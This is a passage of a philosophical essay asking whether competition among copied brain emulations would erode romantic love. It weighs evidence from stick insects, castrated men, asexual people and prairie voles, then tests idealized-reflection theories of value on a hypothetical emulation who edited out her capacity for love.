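The capacity for love might still cost employers little when an emulation isn't using it. In Hanson's scenario, spurs, the copies that last a day and do most of the work, have no time for romance. If a spur didn't long for anyone, its capacity for love would add almost nothing to its employer's costs. Nearly every mind could then keep that capacity even if few had the chance to act on it, much as female *Timema* carry the genes for a courtship dance they never perform.

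Emulations would also find it easier than animals to recover a lost trait. An asexual lineage whose females can no longer fertilize their eggs has little prospect of returning to sex. A society of emulations that had edited out love could bring it back by running the original scans again, provided someone had kept them. Either some of the loveless minds or the owner of the scans would have to want this.

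The comparison with insects is weakest here, because a stick insect doesn't value courtship and can't notice or prevent its loss in her descendants. Emulations could see love becoming rare and decide to protect it, even if that put them at a disadvantage. They could also decide to get rid of it even if it did them no harm, like Goertzel's friend who wanted to blot out his sexuality. Selection explains what happens to insects without reference to what they want, but emulations' wishes would affect which minds they made.

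The animal evidence is also much more about sex than about love. A male *C. hookeri* typically guards a female for one night, and none of the asexual animals described here is known to form a lasting pair bond. *Sexual conflict as a constraint on asexual reproduction* (Wilner, Bonduriansky and Burke, 2025) notes that few vertebrates reproduce without fertilization, and that nobody has confirmed how many invertebrates reproduce at all. There are few field or laboratory studies of how males and females interact in species that can reproduce without sex. A mammal embryo needs certain genes to come from a father and others from a mother, so an unfertilized egg doesn't develop naturally. There is therefore no all-female species of pair-bonding mammal in which to see whether attachment would last without sexual reproduction.

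## Whether human desire and attachment depend on reproduction

Many people have sex and fall in love without having children. Others lose their sexual desire through illness or surgery, or never had any. No human population has stopped reproducing sexually, as some stick insects have, but these people are better evidence about emulations than the insects are, because emulations would start out with human minds.

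### Partners without children

In *Contraceptive Use by Method* (2019), the United Nations estimated that 922 million women of childbearing age, or their partners, were using contraception. Many only wanted to delay a birth, but about 219 million relied on female sterilization, which is usually permanent. Most of these women already had children. They would have had little reason to be sterilized unless they expected to keep having sex.

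Same-sex couples can't conceive together and are less likely than heterosexual couples to raise children. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld followed about 3,000 American couples for *Couple Longevity in the Era of Same-Sex Marriage in the United States* (2014). Same-sex couples who considered themselves married broke up at about the same rate as married heterosexual couples. If human couples stayed together because of shared children, the same-sex couples should have broken up more often.

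Children may even strain the bond. Twenge, Campbell and Foster (2003), in *Parenthood and Marital Satisfaction*, combined the results of about 90 studies and found that parents were slightly less satisfied with their marriages than people without children. The gap was largest for mothers of infants, of whom 38% were highly satisfied, compared with 62% of childless women. Some of the childless women had chosen not to have children, but others were infertile or still planning a family. Unhappy couples without children may also divorce sooner, which would raise the average satisfaction of the childless couples who stay married.

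Sexual activity continues after menopause but declines with age. Lindau, Schumm and colleagues (2007), in *A Study of Sexuality and Health among Older Adults in the United States*, interviewed 3,005 people aged 57 to 85. Among women, 62% of those aged 57 to 64 had had sex with a partner in the past year, compared with 40% of those aged 65 to 74 and 17% of those aged 75 to 85. Loss of fertility can't explain this decline, which continues for decades after menopause. Many of the women were widows, and *Older Women's Sexual Desire Problems*, a review, identifies men's erectile problems as a major reason older couples stop having sex. Among people aged 80 to 102 who were still sexually active, the favorite activity was caressing each other.

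Contraception may already be changing what selection favors. A person with a strong sex drive and no interest in children would once have had several anyway, but may now have none, so selection could come to favor a desire for children more than a desire for sex. The human cases show that love and desire persist within lifetimes and cultures, but they don't show whether either would persist through hundreds of rounds of copying in which employers selected for output.

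### Why people are having less sex

Sex and partnership can also become less common without any genetic change. *The Sex Recession* (Bailey and Wilcox, 2025) analyzed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share of adults aged 18 to 64 who had sex at least once a week fell from 55% in 1990 to 37% in 2024. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who had gone a year without sex rose from 12% in 2010 to 24% in 2024. The survey has moved partly online since 2021, which may have changed how people answer, but the decline began well before that.

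Some of the decline is due to fewer young people living with a partner, and some to couples having sex less often. South and Lei (2021), in *Why Are Fewer Young Adults Having Casual Sex?*, found that less drinking accounted for about a quarter of the decline in casual sex among American women aged 18 to 23 between 2007 and 2017. Among men of the same age, less drinking, more computer gaming and living with parents all contributed. Ueda, Mercer and colleagues (2020) found that men with low incomes or without full-time work were more likely to be sexually inactive. The psychologist Paul Eastwick, interviewed by UC Davis about his book *Bonded by Evolution* (2026), blames a slow decline in socializing since the internet became widely available. He thinks dating apps make matters worse because they lead people to judge one another on looks, and compatibility is hard to detect from a profile.

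Most of these explanations concern people's chances of finding a partner, which can fall even if they want one as much as ever. Japan has better evidence on whether people want a partner. In its 2021 National Fertility Survey, about a third of unmarried people aged 18 to 34 were single and had no particular wish for a relationship, a larger share than in 2015. Yet more than 80% of all unmarried people in that age group still intended to marry someday. In the United States, the Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the share of adults living without a spouse or partner had fallen from 44% in 2019 to 42% in 2023.

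A change in circumstances can reduce sexual activity by a third within a few decades. Emulations would face much larger changes than the arrival of dating apps, so their behavior could change greatly before selection had any effect. Such a change would also be easier to reverse than one caused by selection, because the capacity for desire would remain.

### Men without testosterone

Hanson relies on four publications about castrated men when he predicts that emulations with a weakened sex drive would still want partners. The broadest is Aucoin and Wassersug's *The sexuality and social performance of androgen-deprived (castrated) men throughout history* (2006), which used secondary sources on Rome, Byzantium, early Islamic societies, the Ottoman Empire, China and the Italian castrati, singers castrated as boys to preserve their high voices. It found that eunuchs often held powerful positions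 and were often sexually active. But chroniclers wrote about court officials and opera stars, and had little reason to record ordinary eunuchs' private lives. Aucoin and Wassersug also wanted to reassure cancer patients, which may have affected the cases they emphasized.

In *Eunuchs in contemporary society*, Johnson, Brett and colleagues (2007) surveyed 135 men who had chosen castration, reaching them through a website for people interested in it. Those who had surgery had been interested in castration for an average of 18 years beforehand. Men who used drugs instead were more likely to want control over their sex drive. In the second part of the report, which Hanson cites, Brett and colleagues listed loss of libido among the most common side effects.

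Hanson's other two sources add less. For *Castration and personality* (2013), Treleaven, Jackowich and colleagues gave personality tests to 122 men without normal androgen levels and 1,229 men with them. The first group was a little more agreeable, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only the 33 men who also took estrogen scored clearly higher. This is weak support for Hanson's claim that castration makes men more sympathetic, and a personality test can't show whether they wanted to marry.

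*Mastering Emasculation* (2009) is a personal essay by Richard Wassersug, a biologist who co-wrote most of these studies and takes androgen-blocking drugs for prostate cancer. In an earlier essay for Times Higher Education, *In becoming a eunuch, I became a better man*, he said he found multitasking harder but could still concentrate on a single task and remained productive. Hanson, by contrast, says castrated men are better at multitasking. One man's experience can't settle this, but an employer might want to check how the edit affects multitasking before buying it.

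Later surveys from the same website support Hanson's main point better than the ones he had. *Choosing Castration* (Wibowo, Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes 208 castrated men, 62.5% of whom were in a relationship. Among the 128 who weren't taking androgens, 59% had a partner, and only 26% said they had no interest in sex with other people. In *Gender preference in the sexual attractions, fantasies, and relationships*, Handy, Jackowich and colleagues (2016) asked 294 men to compare the year before castration with the year after. Between 8% and 11% became non-sexual, most often those taking neither testosterone nor estrogen, and 37% had sex at least several times a week.

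That last figure looks high for sex with a partner. *Sexual activities, erectile dysfunction, and the use of sexual management strategies* reports a later survey of 363 users of the site, most of whom had not been castrated. Only 8.8% had sex with a partner several times a week, while 56.2% masturbated that often. Handy's respondents may have counted masturbation, or many may have been on hormones.

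A larger problem with the partnership figures is that many of the men Wibowo and colleagues surveyed had probably met their partners before castration, since they were 47 on average when castrated and 52 when they answered. The survey shows that a bond can outlast the hormone, but it is much weaker evidence that a man without the hormone would form a new bond.

### Couples who lose sex

Men on hormone therapy for prostate cancer are a better test in one respect, because they lose their testosterone for medical reasons and not because they wanted to stop being sexual. The therapy stops the supply of androgens that the cancer needs to grow. *Sexual healing in patients with prostate cancer on hormone therapy* (2015) reports that desire decreases within three or four months. However, SexHealthMatters' *Androgen Deprivation Therapy Doesn't Always Diminish Sexual Interest* describes research in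 which many patients remained interested in sex.

*Maintaining intimacy for prostate cancer patients on androgen deprivation therapy*, a review, links the treatment to a weaker bond between husband and wife, which suggests that attachment is not fully independent of desire. Some couples, however, said that they had become closer. The couples who did best knew about the side effects in advance and agreed about what the loss of sex meant to them.

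Interviews suggest why couples who disagree do badly. In *The experiences and needs of couples affected by prostate cancer*, some couples aged 65 and under said that losing sex had weakened their sense of being a "we". One wife in her forties felt "almost like a widow". She still wanted sex, and said she became bad-tempered when her husband withdrew physically. Men in *Psychosexual experiences of men following radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Johannesburg* also described guilt, frustration and emotional distance from their wives.

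The loss may become easier with age or time. *Sexuality in the light of awareness of approaching mortality* includes a 77-year-old man who gave up sex after a prostate operation 14 years earlier. He said he and his wife still hugged and kissed "out of love". It is hard to know how much of the distance in the other marriages came from lost desire and how much from cancer, fatigue and fear of death.

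Nozick's idea that love creates a "we" fits these couples well. The union survives the loss of sex if both partners can accept it, but one partner's loss of desire also affects the other. An employer who switched off desire in a married emulation would therefore change two people's lives. Asking both partners first and editing them together would probably do less damage.

### Love without desire, and desire without love

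Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction, but many fall in love. *Ace and Aro* (Antonsen, Zdaniuk and colleagues, 2020) combined data on 4,032 people who identified as asexual and found that 74% experienced romantic attraction. The rest were aromantic, meaning they rarely or never felt it. The romantic group was more likely to be in a relationship. Most participants were young and came from online communities, where people who want to discuss relationships may be overrepresented, so the share among all asexual people could be quite different. Still, thousands of people report wanting romance without wanting sex, which is hard to explain if romantic desire depends on sexual desire.

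Some aromantic people want sex but don't fall in love. Researchers have studied them much less than asexual people, partly because they have recruited mainly through asexual groups. People who would not call themselves asexual or aromantic also sometimes feel love or sexual desire without the other for a time. For *Love and Limerence* (1979), the psychologist Dorothy Tennov asked several hundred people about their experience of infatuation. Of those she asked, 61% of the women and 35% of the men said they had been in love without feeling any need for sex, and 53% of the women and 79% of the men said they had felt sexual attraction without any trace of love. Her sample wasn't representative, but the percentages are high enough that they don't need to be exact to show that love and desire can occur separately.

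Children also have crushes. Hatfield, Schmitz and colleagues (1988), in *Passionate Love*, used a questionnaire adapted for children and found strong infatuations at every age from 4 to 18. A four-year-old probably doesn't mean the same thing as a teenager by such answers, but teachers and parents will recognize the ten-year-old who can think about only one classmate, at an age when the hormonal changes of puberty have barely begun.

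In *What Does Sexual Orientation Orient?* (2003), the psychologist Lisa Diamond draws this evidence together to argue that sexual desire and romantic love are separate systems, and that either can lead to the other. Some women she interviewed fell in love with a close friend and only then began to desire her, although they had not been attracted to women before.

If Diamond is right, an emulation with its sex drive switched off could still fall in love, but not through sexual desire. Falling in love might also revive the desire that the edit had suppressed. Lifelong asexuality is a poor guide to how well such an edit would work, because asexual people grew up without the desire and built their lives accordingly. Men on hormone therapy are probably a better guide, because they lose a desire they are used to having.

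### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Attachment is harder to remove than it once seemed. Most of what biologists know about its chemistry comes from the prairie vole, a small North American rodent. *But What Behavior?* recounts that field researchers kept catching the same pairs of prairie voles together in their traps but usually caught montane voles, a related species, alone. To study the difference, laboratories developed the partner preference test, in which a vole can spend time with its partner, with a stranger of the partner's sex, or alone. If it huddles mostly with its partner, researchers count the two as bonded.

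For thirty years, results suggested that attachment in prairie voles depended on oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer her partner, and blocking the hormone with a drug prevented that preference. Oxytocin would therefore have been the first target for anyone who wanted to remove attachment from a mind.

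Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to produce voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week with a partner, the edited voles preferred that partner to a stranger, as normal voles do. In *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, the team calls this result surprising. Females without the receptor also gave birth, and the parents raised their young.

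At least two explanations could reconcile this with the drug experiments. The drugs may have also blocked other receptors, such as those for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* notes that blocking one vasopressin receptor in males before they mate can prevent a bond from forming. Alternatively, a brain that never had the oxytocin receptor may have developed another way of forming bonds, whereas a drug disables the receptor in an adult brain that has come to rely on it. Editing an emulation of a scanned adult would be more like giving the drug, because the brain would have developed with the part being removed. The voles' resilience therefore doesn't guarantee that an emulation's attachment would survive such an edit.

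Later experiments found that the receptor does matter, though less than researchers had thought. *Effects of Oxytocin Receptor Agonism on Acquisition and Expression of Pair Bonding* includes a preference for mating with the partner among the signs of a pair bond. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2024), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, followed pairs over time and found that voles can show some of these signs without others. Voles without the receptor formed a preference for their partners but were less likely to reject new potential mates afterwards. The mutation also changed how newly introduced partners behaved, with different effects in males and females.

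Prairie voles also form attachments to companions of the same sex. In *Oxytocin receptors mediate social selectivity in prairie vole peer relationships*, Black and colleagues (2025) found that normal females came to prefer a familiar companion after about a day together, while females edited to lack the oxytocin receptor needed up to a week. Some reviews, such as *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, still say that vole bonds rely on oxytocin. This is defensible if it means that oxytocin makes bonds form faster and become more exclusive, but the edited voles show that bonds can form without it.

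The vole experiments are only partly encouraging for someone hoping to edit out a single motive. Removing one receptor weakened exclusiveness but left the preference for a partner, which is roughly what an engineer would want who thought jealousy was a nuisance and attachment was worth keeping. But it also unintentionally slowed the formation of friendships. Researchers had studied this pair bond, the best understood in biology, for thirty years, and they expected the same mutation to abolish it. An engineer working on human love would know far less about the mechanism and should expect to be wrong about what an edit will do. Engineers who could run thousands of test copies would learn much faster than vole researchers, but some of the copies would suffer.

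### What a partner costs

Bostrom's forecast depends on love being a net burden on a worker, but Hanson points out that productive people tend to be married. Several researchers have studied whether marriage makes men earn more or whether men with better prospects are more likely to marry.

Antonovics and Town (2004), in *Are All the Good Men Married?*, compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. Where one twin was married and the other wasn't, the married twin earned about 26% more. The comparison rules out many explanations for the gap, but a twin who happened to get a good job may then have found it easier to marry.

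*Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?* (Ludwig and Brüderl, 2018) used a survey that had followed American men since 1979. Before they married, men's wages were already rising faster than those of men who did not marry. After accounting for this, the study found that marriage made no difference to wages.

In the earlier illustration, lovers who gave 5% of their working time to romance needed to produce about 5.3% more per hour to keep up with their rivals. The twin study puts the gain from marriage well above that, and the panel study puts it at zero. The panel study is more convincing because it addresses the problem of timing, which the twin study does not. Even if the twin study's estimate is right, some of the gain may come from having a wife who does the housework, and emulations would have hardly any housework. Wages are also an imperfect measure of output, since some employers may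 prefer married men.

The evidence on creative work is less favorable to love. Satoshi Kanazawa, in *Why Productivity Fades with Age* (2003), studied the biographies of 280 scientists and found that the married ones tended to stop making important contributions sooner than those who never married. He thinks men do great work partly to attract women and lose that motive once they marry. If so, an employer might prefer a worker who keeps hoping to find love but never does. But marriage usually brought children, who take up a lot of time, and scientists who cared only about their work may have been less likely to marry.

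New love probably impairs concentration more than old love does. Van Steenbergen, Langeslag and colleagues (2014), in *Reduced cognitive control in passionate lovers*, tested 43 people who had been in a relationship for less than six months. Those who were most intensely in love were worst at ignoring distracting information. The researchers didn't test the same people before they fell in love, so easily distracted people may fall in love more intensely. An employer who accepted the finding could wait to copy a worker until he or she had been married for a few years.

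People with partners also tend to be healthier, but selection explains some of that difference too. *Accounting for the Physical and Mental Health Benefits of Entry Into Marriage* (Horn, Xu and colleagues, 2013) studied young American adults, including twins and siblings. Married people were physically healthier, but the difference disappeared when they were compared with their own twins and siblings. For depression and similar problems, part of the benefit of living with a partner remained. This mental benefit is the one that would matter to an emulation, which can't have a heart attack but could become too miserable to work. The participants were in their twenties and early thirties, so the study can't show the effects of living alone for fifty years.

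Testosterone contributes to sexual desire in human males, but it also seems to harm them. *Evolution of sexually dimorphic longevity in humans* describes how androgens appear to suppress immunity and worsen blood fats, and cites a study of eunuchs at the Korean royal court. In that study, Min, Lee and Park (2012) used a genealogical record to work out the lifespans of 81 eunuchs, who lived 14 to 19 years longer than uncastrated men of similar rank. An emulation has no arteries or immune system, so it could keep the desire without shortening its life.

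## What idealized reflection would say about a loveless future

An emulation who read the evidence on marriage, hormones and castration could roughly predict how switching off desire would affect her work and friendships. She would still have to decide whether she wanted that on reflection, and not just while upset after a breakup. Bostrom raises the same kind of question about whole worlds when he asks whether people would "upon reflection" favor one in which strange new kinds of mind had replaced human ones.

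### Advisers, acquaintance and extrapolation

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks what people want is a poor guide to what is good for them, because they are often ignorant, confused or in a hurry. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, since both depend on how the person is made as well as on the thing. To work out what is good for an actual person, A, he imagines an adviser, A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

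Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want water.

According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton designed the roundabout wording "want A to want" to avoid the known mistake of forgetting that idealizing people changes what they need. A+ already knows everything, so she has no use for a doctor's advice, but A may need it badly.

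David Lewis put more weight on experience. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) applies this to individuals. Something is a value for you if you would want to want it, supposing you were perfectly acquainted with it and deliberating as clearly as possible. Something can therefore be a value for a person who doesn't yet want it, or even want to want it, because she has never encountered it. Bostrom uses the theory to argue that some goods of an enhanced, "posthuman" life may already be values for ordinary humans who can't imagine them.

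Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to everyone at once. It suggests that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* explains that being more the people we wished we were means keeping the traits we approve of in ourselves and losing the ones we don't. The machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it leaves the options open where it is hard to tell what someone would choose. Our present selves also get some say in how our wishes are extrapolated.

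### Clara and Dora

Suppose Clara is an emulation of a woman who has been in love three times, once happily. She is now single and is considering an edit that would permanently remove both her sexual desire and her capacity to fall in love. One of her copies, Dora, had the edit five years ago. Dora has a job she likes and several close friends. She remembers the men Clara loved but can't quite recall why they mattered so much. She says, truthfully, that she is content.

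On Railton's theory, we ask Clara+, who knows what would become of Clara with and without the edit. She will probably want Clara to keep the capacity for love if it would lead to a long and happy marriage, but she may tell Clara to go ahead with the edit if the alternative is twenty years of pining for people who don't want her. So the theory has no general answer to whether love is worth keeping, and Railton would not expect one, since he doubts that any one kind of life suits everybody.

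Dora+ is harder to predict. She knows that engineers could reverse the edit, and she knows every fact about what love would then be like for Dora. Whether she would want it depends on what Railton's "imaginative powers" include. Knowing about love normally makes people want it through the machinery that the edit removed. If Dora+ has only Dora's machinery, she could know everything about love and still not want it. If she regains the missing machinery so that she can imagine love properly, idealizing her has already undone the edit before anyone asks what she would want.

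The same difficulty affects Lewis's theory, which requires perfect acquaintance. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, points out that a child can hardly understand romantic love or why adults make so much of it. He suggests that we may all be like children when it comes to emotions that posthumans could feel. Unlike the child, Dora has been in love and remembers it. But she may remember it as someone who has just eaten a large meal remembers being hungry, accurately but without any appetite.

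Lewis also asks what a person would want to want. A man who doesn't enjoy opera may wish that he did. Similarly, Dora might not desire romance but wish that she did after learning what she was missing. Or she might consider Clara's last breakup and feel relieved that she doesn't desire romance.

If they end up disagreeing, Lewis has to say who counts as "we", a question he says any theory like his must answer. Love could be a value for minds disposed like Clara and not for minds disposed like Dora. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for such theories. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. That is troubling for a population whose dispositions an engineer can change in an afternoon.

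Yudkowsky's proposal has a simple answer when two people disagree. Their wishes don't cohere, so the machine should neither abolish romance nor restore it in Dora. Copying makes the problem harder. An employer who liked Dora's work could make a million copies of her by next week, and anyone extrapolating the wishes of the whole population would have to decide whether the copies count as a million people or one. The clause about being the people we wish we were is also risky for love. Clara may dislike how jealous and needy she becomes in relationships, and a version of her without these traits might not be capable of much romance.

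So Clara and Dora could disagree under any of the proposals, even though they share every memory up to five years ago.

### Whether anyone could compare the two lives

Idealized reflection requires someone to compare the loving life with the loveless one, and two philosophers doubt that anyone could. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". The adviser needs to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and Sobel considers two ways she might learn it. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but she would not experience them as the original person would, because remembering earlier loves would change what a first love is like. Or she could live each life with no memory of the others and recall them all at the end. She would then have conflicting verdicts, each of which seemed right when she reached it,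 and no obvious way to weigh them.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what we can appreciate depends on what we are like. Applied to Clara, the objection is that an adviser would have to be vulnerable to love to fully understand the loving life and indifferent to it to fully understand Dora's, and no one can be both at once. If the adviser is unlike either of them, Clara can reasonably ask why she should care what the adviser thinks.

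The usual reply is that a comparison can be useful without being perfect. You don't need to have lived as a galley slave to know that you would rather be a librarian. A theory can also leave some pairs of lives unranked, as ordinary judgment does. This reply works for extreme cases but less well for Clara and Dora, whose lives both go fairly well.

Emulations could get closer to a fair comparison than humans can. Clara could make four copies. Two would live for ten years with the capacity for love and then ten without it, and the other two would do the reverse. At the end, engineers would switch the capacity on in one member of each pair and off in the other, and ask all four which decade was better. At a thousand times human speed, the answers would arrive in just over a week. If all four agreed, Clara would have better evidence than any philosopher has had. If the two who could love chose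 love and the two who couldn't chose to do without it, she would learn that the verdict depends on the state of the judge. (She would also have created four people, at least two of whom might resent it.)

The second result would be a problem for any theory on which the better life is the one a person prefers. Clara would prefer the loving life if she had love and the loveless one if she didn't, so each life would be better than the other. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues that this approach is incoherent and that a person's preferences between two lives shouldn't decide which is better for her. In his view, we should consider only how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it.

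If Bykvist is right, neither Dora's indifference to love nor Clara's horror at the edit counts against the other's life. We should ask how strongly each of them favors the life she has. Dora is content. Clara might have been ecstatic one year and desperate the next, so her life could rank above or below Dora's. However, this test would favor anyone whom engineers had designed to delight in very little.

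### Choosing how to idealize

A version of Clara who had read everything and thought for a century might disagree with one who had lived a thousand lives, or with one who had talked it over with friends for a year. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith argues that there are many ways of idealizing a person, that they can give different answers, and that nothing outside the person's values picks out the correct one. Clara already gives some weight to emotion if she chooses a procedure that keeps her emotions intact, and to calm if she chooses one that calms her down first. Asking an ideal version of herself to choose doesn't solve the problem, because she would first have to decide how to make that version.

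Carlsmith allows that reflection can still be useful, since people can learn more and think harder. But at some point they have to decide what to care about, and no hypothetical self can decide for them. He also doubts that he would have to defer to a vastly enlarged version of himself whose aims seemed alien to him. Clara could say the same if Clara+ told her to give up love.

David Enoch raises a related puzzle in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in fixing it. Similarly, if love's value depends entirely on people's attitudes, it is unclear why we should correct those attitudes first. One possible answer is that people already want to act on corrected desires, as Lonnie would if he learned about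 his dehydration. That gives Clara a reason to get the facts right, but much less reason to accept an adviser who differs from her in temperament as well as information.

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* suggests a limit on how far idealization should go. According to the paper, the intuition behind theories of this kind is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. This limit rules out judging Clara's life by a cold adviser's ends, or Dora's by a romantic adviser's.

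### Reflection that starts without love

Nearly everyone who reflects on love already wants it. Aromantic people are an exception, and many of them have thought about the subject more than most people have. If copied minds lost the capacity for love, their reflection would start where Dora's does. They could be as careful and well informed as anyone and still see no reason to bring romance back.

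The change could also happen too slowly for anybody to object. Suppose each generation of minds cares about romance 10% less than the one before and thinks its own level is about right. After 20 generations, interest would fall to about 12% of its original level. Each generation would have approved of the small change that produced it, but the first would have rejected the total change. It would then matter a great deal when Yudkowsky's machine did its extrapolating, because it could start from the people alive before copying began, who mostly fall in love, or from the twentieth generation, which hardly does.

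The first generation's being ours is a poor reason to trust its judgment, since every generation has found its descendants shocking. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might agree that life had improved and still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects even a very good future to shock us too, so Clara's dismay at a world of Doras doesn't prove that it is worse. He adds that shocking people doesn't show that a change is good, because most possible changes are for the worse. I take that to mean that dismay is weak evidence that a change is bad, which seems right to me.

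Yudkowsky also describes trying to invent a better world that would offend him. He put in every arguably good idea that he disliked, including a ban on textbooks. As he worked on it, he began to find the place attractive and to wonder whether textbooks spoiled the fun of science. If a few weeks of imagining can make someone who loves textbooks doubt their value, the order in which Clara considers the arguments could easily affect her conclusion.

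Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A man who has climbed the ridge reports plains, lakes and a sea, and it would be odd to assume that everything valuable was in the valley. Clara therefore has reason to think that Dora's descendants might one day feel something better than romance that she can't imagine. She has less reason to have the edit herself, because Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman is strongest for changes that add capacities without sacrificing old ones. Dora gave up a capacity and has so far gained only some free evenings.

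### Whether Dora's contentment counts

Bostrom would give Dora's contentment some weight, since he thinks the people who lead a kind of life are usually its best judges. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and patients in general would give up much less than the people speaking for them had assumed. Clara may be too gloomy about Dora's life, as outsiders often are about lives they haven't led.

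But people can be content with things that are plainly bad for them. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the example of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows were no healthier, but they had learned to expect so little that they did not complain.

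Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. Dora did this. She knew what she was giving up and had other options, so her contentment counts for more than the fox's. It would count for less if no employer would hire an emulation who could still fall in love. Elster also suggests checking whether people are free to do what they say they don't want. If engineers offered to restore Dora's capacity at no cost and she turned them down, we would have some reason to believe her.

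Dora's copies complicate this, because they would all remember making her choice. Any who regretted it could hardly complain that someone else had imposed it on them. A mind that engineers designed without love would have no such memory. Its contentment would be real but would tell us little about love, just as the contentment of a person who has never heard of music tells us little about music.

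The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that the idea is easy to misuse. If we already believe that a disability makes life worse, we can dismiss every disabled person who disagrees as having adapted, and then no testimony could change our minds. Clara would be doing the same if she took Dora's contentment as proof of how much damage the edit had done.

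But someone who loses the use of their legs keeps the feelings they use to judge how their life is going, whereas Dora's edit removed one of the feelings she would need to notice a loss. So her contentment is good evidence that the loveless life isn't miserable, but it does little to show that nothing is missing.

### Evolution's part in what we value

A defender of the loveless future could say that Clara's attachment to love is just an evolutionary leftover. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) contains the best-known argument of this kind, though it is about much more than love. Street points out that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants, so nearly everyone now thinks there is reason to care for one's children.

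Realists hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. Street asks how natural selection is related to these facts about value. If there is no relation, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our evolved values were correct. She compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could instead say that our ancestors did better because they could detect what was valuable. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one, since caring for children would have spread whether or not it was valuable. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

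Explaining love by selection doesn't count against love in particular. Selection also explains the belief that pain is bad, and it would explain a preference for work among minds that employers had copied for their output. Anyone who gives up love because selection explains it should also give up efficiency.

Street's argument also has little force against Railton and Lewis, because they already make a person's good depend on what she would want or value. On their theories, there is no independent fact that evolution could have led us to miss. On Street's own view, which is close to theirs, Clara has reason to keep love if keeping it follows from what she most deeply values.

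Some philosophers have tried to narrow the argument. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), argue that selection easily explains why people favor themselves and their families, but not why some conclude that everyone's good matters equally. They think we should distrust the first kind of judgment but can keep the second. This would cast doubt on a lover's belief that one person matters more than all the others, but it would not show that people are better off without lovers, because an impartial judge could see that love makes many lives go better. Selection has probably also shaped impartial concern, since a reputation for fairness wins allies.

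Enoch gives a realist reply to Street in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He suggests that survival, or something close to it, is good, so when selection pushed our ancestors towards attitudes that helped them survive, it also pushed them towards roughly correct ones. Critics object that he assumes a value in order to defend our knowledge of values. The reply helps Dora's descendants at least as much as it helps Clara, since they could say that attitudes which help minds keep existing are correct for the same reason.

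Yudkowsky denies that there is any coincidence, since people judge what evolution produced by values that evolution also gave them. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, he explains that flowers evolved to attract bees, and that humans probably came to like flowers because they grow on fertile land. He thinks it would be far too much of a coincidence if flowers were also beautiful by a standard written in the stars. He sees no reason to enjoy them less, and says that someone who can't take joy in things that have an explanation will have an empty life. This reply suits people who already enjoy flowers or love, but Dora can agree with all of it without changing.

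### Where the methods agree

If competition removed love from a population that wanted to keep it, the way it happened would be wrong by all three methods. Clara+ might advise Clara to give up love or to keep it, but competition among emulated accountants would remove it whether or not they were better off with it. Lewis's theory gives the same result for anyone who would want to want love once fully acquainted with it, and Yudkowsky's machine could not endorse a change that most people's extrapolated wishes opposed. Dora is glad she had the edit, but she can agree too, because she chose it. Minds born after the loss might not regret it, but they could see that their ancestors had reason to.

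The methods also give a reason to keep the loss reversible, since they all allow that people may be mistaken. Keeping scans and a working procedure for restoring the capacity would let later minds correct a mistake. Clara and Dora could both support this, though someone would have to pay for the storage under fierce competition.

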